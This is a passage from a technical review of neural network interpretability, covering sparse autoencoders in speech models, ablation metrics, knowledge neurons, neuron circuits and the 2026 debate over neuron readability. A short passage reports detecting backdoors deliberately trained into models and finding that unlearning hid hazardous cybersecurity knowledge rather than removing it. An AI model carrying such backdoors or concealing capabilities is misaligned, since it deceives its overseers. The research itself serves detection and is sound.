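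The classifier then received either a list of which features were active or the sizes of the activations, sorted so that it couldn't tell which feature each belonged to. In SpeechTokenizer and Mimi, which were trained partly to imitate a speech model, the list was much more useful. With the sparsest SAEs, SpeechTokenizer's F1 fell by about 7 points when the classifier received only the list and by 24 to 29 when it received only the sizes. In DAC, the sizes were more useful, with a drop of only 3 to 5 points. Sizes without identities measure little more than overall activation strength. The recordings came from 11 datasets, so in DAC the classifier may have picked up differences in recording conditions along with accents.

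### Changing features and checking the result

Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences when a recording contains only noise. To reduce these errors, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues trained a classifier to predict them from SAE features, took the 100 features with the largest weights, and shifted each one in the direction that made an error less likely. The share of non-speech clips that Whisper treated as speech fell from 37 to 11 percent on average over three datasets, while Whisper's word error rate on clear English speech rose from 5.1 to 5.5 percent. A shift three times as large almost eliminated false detections but left Whisper almost unable to transcribe speech, with a word error rate of 98.4 percent.

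Part of the improvement came from inserting the SAE, not from the chosen features. On one of the three datasets, insertion alone lowered the rate of false detections from 0.51 to 0.36.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, repeated the experiment with fewer features and a larger set of sounds, and also tested Chinese:

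| Model | Non-speech clips treated as speech | Word errors, English | Character errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 72.6% | 3.50% | 27.0% |
| With 25 features shifted | 14.1% | 4.45% | 93.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% | 2.11% | 10.5% |
| With 10 features shifted in one layer | 29.0% | 2.38% | 39.3% |
| With 10 features shifted in two layers | 27.3% | 3.70% | 66.2% |

The method made Chinese transcription nearly useless, which could not have been seen from the English results alone. The researchers suggest this happened because the SAE's training data lacked Chinese speech. On one set of city noises, an existing method that retrains a few of Whisper's attention heads had fewer false detections than the two-layer version (15.5 percent against 19.9 percent) and fewer English errors.

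SAE features predicted the errors about as well as the original activations did, but were better for preventing them. Shifting the large model's activations along the difference between two averages lowered false detections only to 82.4 percent. Both studies judged success by Whisper's own confidence scores, so they don't show how many invented sentences remained.

Faisal and colleagues used the features from *AR&D* to change Qwen2-Audio's answers about audio clips. Raising features for happiness changed its answer from neutral to happy for 75 percent of clips, compared with 13 percent when they changed the original coordinates instead. The change from happy to angry worked for 47 percent. These results support the features' names better than the listening test does, but the researchers didn't report whether the model's other answers got worse.

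In a follow-up on codecs, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained on frames instead of averages so that they could edit the sound. For each group of speakers, they took the top 30 features that were active more often in that group than in another. They set the target group's active features to a positive number and the original group's active features to the matching negative number. Other networks estimated the gender, age and accent of the resulting voice.

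Gender was the easiest to change. The classifier labeled altered female voices as male in all five codecs, and altered male voices as female in three. Making older speakers sound younger worked in every codec, but the reverse was weak, raising the estimated age of young speakers from about 33 to 52 at most. Changing a South Asian accent to a North American one worked better than the opposite. In Mimi, random features had smaller effects than the selected ones, so the selection did find relevant features.

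The edits also generally made the words harder to recognize and lowered the estimated sound quality, which suggests that the features carry more than the speaker's traits. The researchers chose and tested the features on the same recordings, so the effects may be smaller for new speakers. They also used no human listeners, and a damaged voice can mislead a classifier.

Du and colleagues used both automatic and human judges. They raised six features for each emotion and used another network to measure how similar the resulting speech was to real emotional speech. For anger, the similarity was 0.912 with the chosen features, 0.910 with a difference between averages, which is a simpler method that needs no SAE, and 0.892 with six random features. Twenty people also rated how well the speech expressed the intended emotion, across all the emotions tested. The average ratings, in the same order,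 were 3.22, 3.10 and 1.82 out of 5. Listeners therefore rated the chosen features much higher than random ones, although the automatic scores barely differed, and only slightly higher than the simpler method.

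## Testing whether the model depends on the neurons

To test whether a model depends on a neuron, researchers change the neuron's activation while the model runs and compare the output with that of a normal run.

### Ways to change an activation

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 when it is singular, and both are equally common. On "The secretaries near the cars", a researcher could make these changes:

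| Intervention | New activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Removes the neuron's usual level of 5 along with the sign of a plural |
| Mean ablation | 5 | Removes only the sign of a plural |
| Swapping in the activation from "The secretary near the cars" | 4 | Replaces the sign of a plural with that of a singular |
| Amplification (doubling) | 12 | Raises the activation far above its normal range |

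Zero ablation can mislead because zero may be a value the neuron never takes. If a neuron that responds to plurals always has an activation between 4 and 6, the later layers were trained only on values in that range, and a zero could disrupt them in ways unrelated to plurals. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates attention heads, treats a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence that the model depends on the head in some way. The problem is smaller for a neuron whose activation is usually near zero.

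Mean ablation and swapping keep activations closer to normal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that these methods delete only information that varies across the chosen dataset. If the researcher averaged over plural sentences alone, the mean would be 6 and the ablation would change nothing. The mean can also be an unusual value, since a gated neuron that is always near 6 or −6 may average zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that harms the model's performance least, so that an odd replacement value doesn't make a component look important.

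### Necessity, sufficiency, faithfulness and completeness

A group of neurons is necessary if removing it changes the output a lot, and sufficient if the output stays nearly the same when only that group remains. A common measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities, p, and the new ones, q:

KL = sum of p × ln(p / q) over all tokens

necessity = KL when the researcher removes the group

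sufficiency = KL when the researcher removes everything else

If the model was originally certain of the next token, a KL of 0.05 means the token's probability fell to 95 percent, a KL of 0.7 means it fell to 50 percent, and a KL of 5 means it fell below 1 percent. A sufficient group therefore has a low score on the second measure. "Everything else" often means only the other neurons in the same layers, with attention and the remaining layers left intact.

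Work on circuits uses two related measures. Let m be the model's score on a task, such as the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means the researcher has ablated every unit under study. If the full model scores 5, the circuit alone 4.6, the model without the circuit 1.4 and the fully ablated model 1, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

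A circuit can score well on faithfulness and badly on completeness. If two neurons do the same job and either is enough, a circuit with just one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, which is a bad score, because the other neuron still does the job when the circuit is removed.

Removing any large group will do some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each circuit with a random group of the same size and composition:

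necessity = (accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

If accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent without the random group and to 35 percent without the circuit, this gives 0.5.

### Knowledge neurons

The first large test of whether single neurons hold facts came from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT prompts with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", for 27,738 facts, with several wordings each. They scored each MLP neuron at the blank using integrated gradients:

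attribution = activation × average gradient of the correct answer's probability as the activation rises from 0 to its actual value

The average matters because the gradient at a single point can miss a neuron's effect. Suppose the answer's probability rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 4, the gradient there is zero, even though zeroing the neuron would reduce the probability to 0. The gradient averages 0.25 over the path from 0 to 4, so the attribution is 4 × 0.25, or 1.

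For each prompt, Dai and colleagues selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They then kept only those that recurred across most wordings of the same fact, which left an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

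Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. For neurons chosen by the size of their activation, the changes were below 2 percent. Some of the drop is expected because the fact's neurons were chosen using integrated gradients, which estimate how much the probability falls when a neuron is set to zero. The drop is also modest, since it would take an answer from a probability of 60 percent to about 43 percent.

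Dai and colleagues also tried to change BERT's factual predictions by editing the chosen neurons' output vectors. They subtracted the old answer's word vector and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34 percent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This may show only that the chosen neurons are active on the prompt, because adding a word's vector to any active neuron's output vector would make BERT more likely to predict that word.

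*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar and found one neuron for the singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely, but also "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require them. The probabilities shifted, but BERT's choice between the grammatical and ungrammatical word changed in at most 5.2 percent of cases. In an earlier evaluation on facts, editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7 and 47.9 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

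Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They also tested ROME, a method that edits an MLP weight matrix instead of single neurons. After an edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that the capital of Canada is Rome, but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". These results are good evidence that such edits don't change a fact in all its forms, but weaker evidence that the neurons don't contribute to the fact, because other neurons could also encode it.

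Attribution may also find neurons that aren't specific to a fact. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that, on average over 20 prompts, 7.3 of the 20 neurons with the highest integrated gradients came from the same group of 27 "routing" neurons. The same ones recurred across diverse facts, and removing them improved factual recall by 8 percentage points. A neuron that affects many answers without storing any can therefore have a high attribution.

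Newer evidence is more favourable to single neurons, at least for people and places. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes "entity cells" in Qwen2.5-7B, which are MLP neurons that respond to one entity under different names, misspellings and languages. Suppressing an entity's cells impaired recall of facts about that entity, and activating just one was often enough to steer the model towards those facts. Such a neuron may identify the entity, with many later parts of the model then retrieving the facts about it. That would fit the description of recall in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026).

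### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons can form circuits as small as those made of SAE features. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates. Each example paired plural and singular versions of a sentence, such as "The parents" (are) and "The parent" (is). For each template, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. They then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

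Measuring neurons before the layer's output matrix instead of after it made neuron circuits about 100 times smaller and removed most of the apparent advantage of SAE features. The rest came from the attribution method, although with integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP). RelP runs the model normally but simplifies the calculation of gradients. It treats the attention weights, the normalization factors and the curved part of SiLU as constants, fixed at their values for that input. Each neuron's score is then:

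attribution = (activation − activation on the counterpart sentence) × simplified gradient

For a gated neuron, RelP also halves the attributions to the gate and up inputs, which would otherwise add up to twice the neuron's activation. The earlier neuron had a gate input of 2, an up input of 3 and an activation of 5.28. SiLU(2) is 0.88 × 2, and RelP holds the 0.88 constant, so the gradient for the gate input is 0.88 × 3. Multiplying that by the gate input of 2 gives an attribution of 5.28. The up input also gets 5.28. Halving both makes the attributions add up correctly from layer to layer.

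With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE features. RelP also needed only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten. Neurons remained competitive with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, although the comparison favored the SAEs because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a unit. But agreement in templated sentences is a simple task. Circuits also include connections, and starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness, far too many for a person to read.

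Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the instruction-tuned version of the model. An earlier study had used transcoders on a different model and found separate features for Dallas, Texas and Austin. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

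Multiplying a group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. The researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand and chose a separate constant for each group, so this doesn't show that these neurons make up the whole computation. A test on all 50 questions is more convincing. For most of the questions, scaling one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 to between zero and twice its normal activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

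### Neurons that add

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, even though it represents months in a circle and could count six steps around it.

Feucht and colleagues trained a method to find a small subspace of the residual stream that holds the result. They then took the contents of that subspace from a question about months and swapped them into an ordinary addition prompt. A swap from the August question should make the model answer 14. The model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 percent of cases, and it never named a month.

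They looked for the responsible neurons in layer 18 by measuring how much of each output vector lies in this subspace:

write score = length of the part inside the subspace / length of the whole output vector

Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4 for addition, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. These included all 15 neurons above the threshold for weekdays, all 16 for months and 25 of the 26 for hours. The researchers then zeroed either the 28 neurons or all the others in the layer:

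| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Signs of the 28 flipped | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Flipping the signs did more harm than removing the neurons, probably because the flipped neurons point towards wrong answers instead of just being silent.

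The 28 neurons fall into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group represents the sum's position on a circle of that size. For 18 + 4 = 22, the period-10 group points a fifth of the way round, as it would for 12 or 32. The period-20 group points a tenth of the way round, which rules out 12 and 32. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only the two neurons with period 2, the model shifted probability to neighbouring answers, which are odd when the right answer is even. One period-10 neuron responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. It has a single role in the calculation, though someone who saw only those examples might call it polysemantic.

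The list of 28 neurons is probably incomplete. When only those neurons were kept, most of the new addition errors involved large numbers, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods. The result also depends on how the problem is worded. For a question about the time of a flight, accuracy was 39 percent in the intact model, 20 percent with only the 28 neurons kept, and 23 percent with them removed.

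### Finding groups without choosing a task

Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons without deciding beforehand what the groups should do:

1. For each of 10 million passages, score every neuron at the last token by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the top prediction's log probability. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
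3. Use a clustering program to divide the network of links into groups, at six levels of detail, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons. Set aside 17 "always on" neurons that score highly for more than 20 percent of passages.
4. Test the groups on another 10 million passages, in every combination of the layers they span. A group passes if removing it gives a KL of at least 0.7 and removing the other neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, gives at most 0.2.

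The fourth step also requires a KL of at least 0.7 when the researchers remove the group and the other neurons together. Without this requirement, a group could look sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't depend on.

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer from layer 2 to layer 14, promotes words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential", but without the group it predicts "crucial". On 8,000 passages ending in "an", removing the group gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. Keeping only these six neurons and four others that are always on, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

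Shilov and colleagues then tried every combination of the six on 100 passages where the group had passed the tests, with the layers' other neurons removed except the always-on ones:

| Neurons of the group that remain | Average KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
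| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

A researcher who removed the six neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, even though the neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the group's effect by itself. Another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, is less redundant, and removing one of its neurons raised the KL from 0.05 to 7.37.

Later layers can also hide the effect of an ablation by responding to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, and that late MLP layers normally push down the model's top prediction. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces this erasure to a small set of neurons. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to a token's logit and these neurons respond by subtracting 2. Without the head they subtract nothing,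 so ablating it lowers the logit by 1 instead of 3.

A null result from ablating one neuron therefore proves little. A more informative test is to ablate the neuron together with others that have high attribution on the same inputs, then restore it alone and measure how much of the original output returns. In the "an" group, restoring the layer-14 neuron lowered the KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68.

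For 10.3 percent of the test passages, at least one group passed in at least one layer. With groups of at most 16 neurons, the share was 6.7 percent. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. In a smaller search, the shuffled groups covered about 3 percent of passages, compared with 9.9 percent for the real groups. Some of the coverage may therefore be due to chance, since the method tests so many groups and combinations of layers. A group that passes explains only what its layers contribute to the prediction.

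Groups of neurons selected by activation alone, without gradients, covered less than 3 percent, no better than the shuffled groups. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem in speech models, where switching off the most active neurons didn't affect any one emotion in particular.

The other 90 percent of predictions may also depend on small groups of neurons that the method didn't find. It examines only the last token, puts each neuron in just one group at each level of detail, and can miss behaviour that is rare in its data. Most of the groups it did find handle fairly simple patterns. A language model classified 42 percent of them as completing common phrases and only 4 percent as retrieving facts or computing.

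### How consistent and specific circuits are

A circuit may pass these tests on average but differ from one example to the next, or it may matter equally for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani measured both problems in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10 percent of units with the highest attribution. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these sets. They then calculated:

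reuse = average share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the units, and once with MLP neurons:

| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
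| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and layers were therefore consistent, but they were hardly specific, largely because every task used many of the same MLP layers. Neuron circuits were inconsistent. They were specific, except on a task about who receives an object in a sentence, where removing the task's own neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

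The low reuse of neurons is a smaller problem than it seems. Ten percent of the neurons in the smallest model is about 23,000, and 3.9 percent of those is about 900, several times more than the 200 that Arora and colleagues needed for verb agreement. Many of the remaining neurons in each example's set may have small effects or noisy scores. Different examples may also need different neurons, as a science question about magnets and one about frogs probably do. The same neurons can also serve tasks that people would consider separate, as the addition neurons do.

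A circuit also depends on the method used to find it. For the same task, the neuron circuits found by integrated gradients and by RelP had an average IoU of only 0.16. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tried SAE features, circuits of those features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

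## Deciding whether to study neurons or learned features

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed too polysemantic to study directly. In October and November 2026, several groups argued that this was a mistake. If they are right, a researcher can study the model's own units without training a second network or worrying about what its reconstruction leaves out. The dispute is largely over how much of a neuron's behaviour a short description has to cover.

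### A second look at the image examples

The neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars came from InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. Cammarata now believes it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Another example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector fed into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons would read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

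InceptionV1's last layer had almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Cammarata blames the weak tools of the time and faults in the network's design that later designs fixed. Cammarata retrained the network with a newer design, at the same size and on the same data, and found 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. In a small network, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. This is evidence against superposition in these networks, because superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will mix unrelated concepts. The superposition demonstrated in the toy network is compatible with this result, because the toy network's five concepts had nothing in common and so could not be grouped under a broader one.

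Other evidence from image models is less favourable to neurons. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine models in 2023, people found none easier to explain than GoogLeNet, although most had newer designs. That study measured whether people could predict a unit's activation, which is harder than seeing what its examples have in common. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, neuron-based explanations were less complete and less interpretable than ones based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so its design may partly explain this result.

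### How many neurons have one job

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent aren't yet understood. By contrast, the 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

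The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one function. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. The *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who ignores weak activations would say the *Titanic* neuron represents one ship, while someone who includes them might say it represents sea travel or has three functions. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figure as a rough guide. When only strong activations were counted, closer to 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small.

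A harder problem is that an auditor judges whether two uses are related after seeing both. Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons by recursive generalization, the process that took one neuron from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". The last doesn't contain "iy", and a long enough chain can link almost any two things. Watching the neuron during training shows whether the intermediate steps occurred. Cammarata did this with InceptionV1's original design and found that even the least readable neurons had grown into neighbouring concepts. A useful control would mix examples from two unrelated neurons and count how often the auditor still finds a single function for them.

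*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so evidence against superposition doesn't by itself show that neurons have single meanings.

### Pruning neurons and testing their descriptions

In November, Tigges and colleagues published a more technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They argue that neurons could fail as units of explanation in three ways, and they tested each one. A neuron could have no identifiable role, respond strongly to too many different things, or be hard to describe precisely.

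Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts for each token, which left the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

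Tigges and colleagues looked for a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouping similar patterns of connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method can show that two uses of a neuron are the same computation even when the texts look unrelated. However, the number of modes depends on how finely the researcher groups the connections, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

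They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the activation on each token from the description. Using these predictions in place of the neuron's strong activations undid 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored.
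- **Writing.** Agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is easy when the test uses random text, since a description as broad as "American states" would pass for a neuron that fires only on Colorado. The writing test can miss descriptions that are too narrow, because text written from a description of just one of a neuron's triggers may activate it strongly. Simulation is the most demanding of the three, because the predictions have to be right for each token. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible restoration were 0.08, a score of 73 percent, which covers only strong activations, would mean that the description restored about 0.058.

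### Reading a neuron's effect through later layers

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, judge neurons mainly by what they add to the output, using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced this lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

Vocabulary projection compares a neuron's output vector directly with each token's vector, so it ignores anything later layers do with that output. The J-lens takes later layers into account. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later vector changes when each number in an earlier vector changes slightly. It differs from one context to another, so researchers average it over many token positions:

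token scores = unembedding × average Jacobian × neuron's output vector

Suppose a neuron's output vector is (1, 0), and the vectors for "door" and "key" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Vocabulary projection gives "door" a score of 1 and "key" a score of 0. If later layers typically turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), the J-lens gives "door" 0.2 and "key" 0.9. The neuron would therefore promote "key", which its output vector alone doesn't show.

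Averaging also introduces errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and learns a weight for each, mostly discarding clusters that give poor results. Both versions use one fixed table per layer, so they show a neuron's typical effect and can miss effects that occur only in certain contexts.

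Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. But a neuron that adds only one concept can still respond to several things. The "John" neuron, for example, fires for both a password cracker and a Gospel, and adds "John" in each case. Its role is clear to someone explaining the model's next word, but its activation is ambiguous to someone who wants to know what the text is about.

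The researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This lets a researcher compare neurons in different layers without working out separately what outputs mean in each layer. Changing the model's answer about a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could still follow how the model recalled the fact.

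In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for each task, based on the neurons' top passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens results. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered models about as well as trained methods.

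Neurons also make it easy to compare a model before and after further training, because each neuron has a counterpart in the other version. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to find hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, that researchers had deliberately trained into models. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

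### Larger models use more neurons per token

The pruning result from Tigges and colleagues covers one model, and it looks less impressive in others. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

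| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed at each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even the largest Gemma model needed a much larger share than the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept. If a model depends on a fifth of its neurons at each token, descriptions tested only on the most extreme few percent of activations may leave out much of what the model uses.

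The 7.8 percent figure also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. If its neurons are counted, their rule kept about 18 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it had to keep 12 percent to stay within the same loss limit.

Even if a model needs many neurons, each one is no harder to interpret, and explaining one behaviour may take far fewer. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The number of neurons is a bigger obstacle to explaining everything a model does. Gemma 3 27B needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, and someone reading one description per second would take 79 hours to get through them.

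Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but inneratom-ai found that this holds only for the tokens the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering program made neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from the sorting rather than the neurons. This may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

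### Unusual text and other objections

Descriptions are most valuable when they predict something that a person couldn't guess from the prompt. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the choice of text is therefore crucial, because people study a model's internals partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. The post proposes testing neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron with one clear function in ordinary web text may do something else on these inputs. Learned features have the same problem, because their dictionaries are also learned from a particular corpus.

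Both approaches also need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon reacting to human emotions. The paper points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives. For neurons, one such test would be to run the same audit on a copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights and count how many poles still seem to have one main job.

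Several researchers thought that Cammarata's essay claimed too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports three replies:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier.
- Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, puts the share of a top model's workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 percent, and objects that the essay leaves the public with an unrealistic idea of the field.
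- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall outlook.

International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the essay too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

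Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things. A person could know the main job of every neuron and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer. The essay has also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

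### Many transcoder features are neurons

Many learned features turn out to be neurons, so the choice between studying neurons and studying learned features is not a sharp one. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with learned features in 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

To do this, they needed a single input direction for each pole of a gated neuron, which has two input vectors. When the gate input is large and positive, SiLU barely changes it, so the activation is close to the gate input times the up input:

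gate × up = ((gate + up)² − (gate − up)²) / 4

With a gate input of 2 and an up input of 3, this gives (25 − 1) / 4, or 6, compared with the true activation of 5.28. With an up input of −3, it gives −6. Large positive activations therefore occur when the residual vector lines up with the sum of the two input vectors, and large negative ones when it lines up with their difference.

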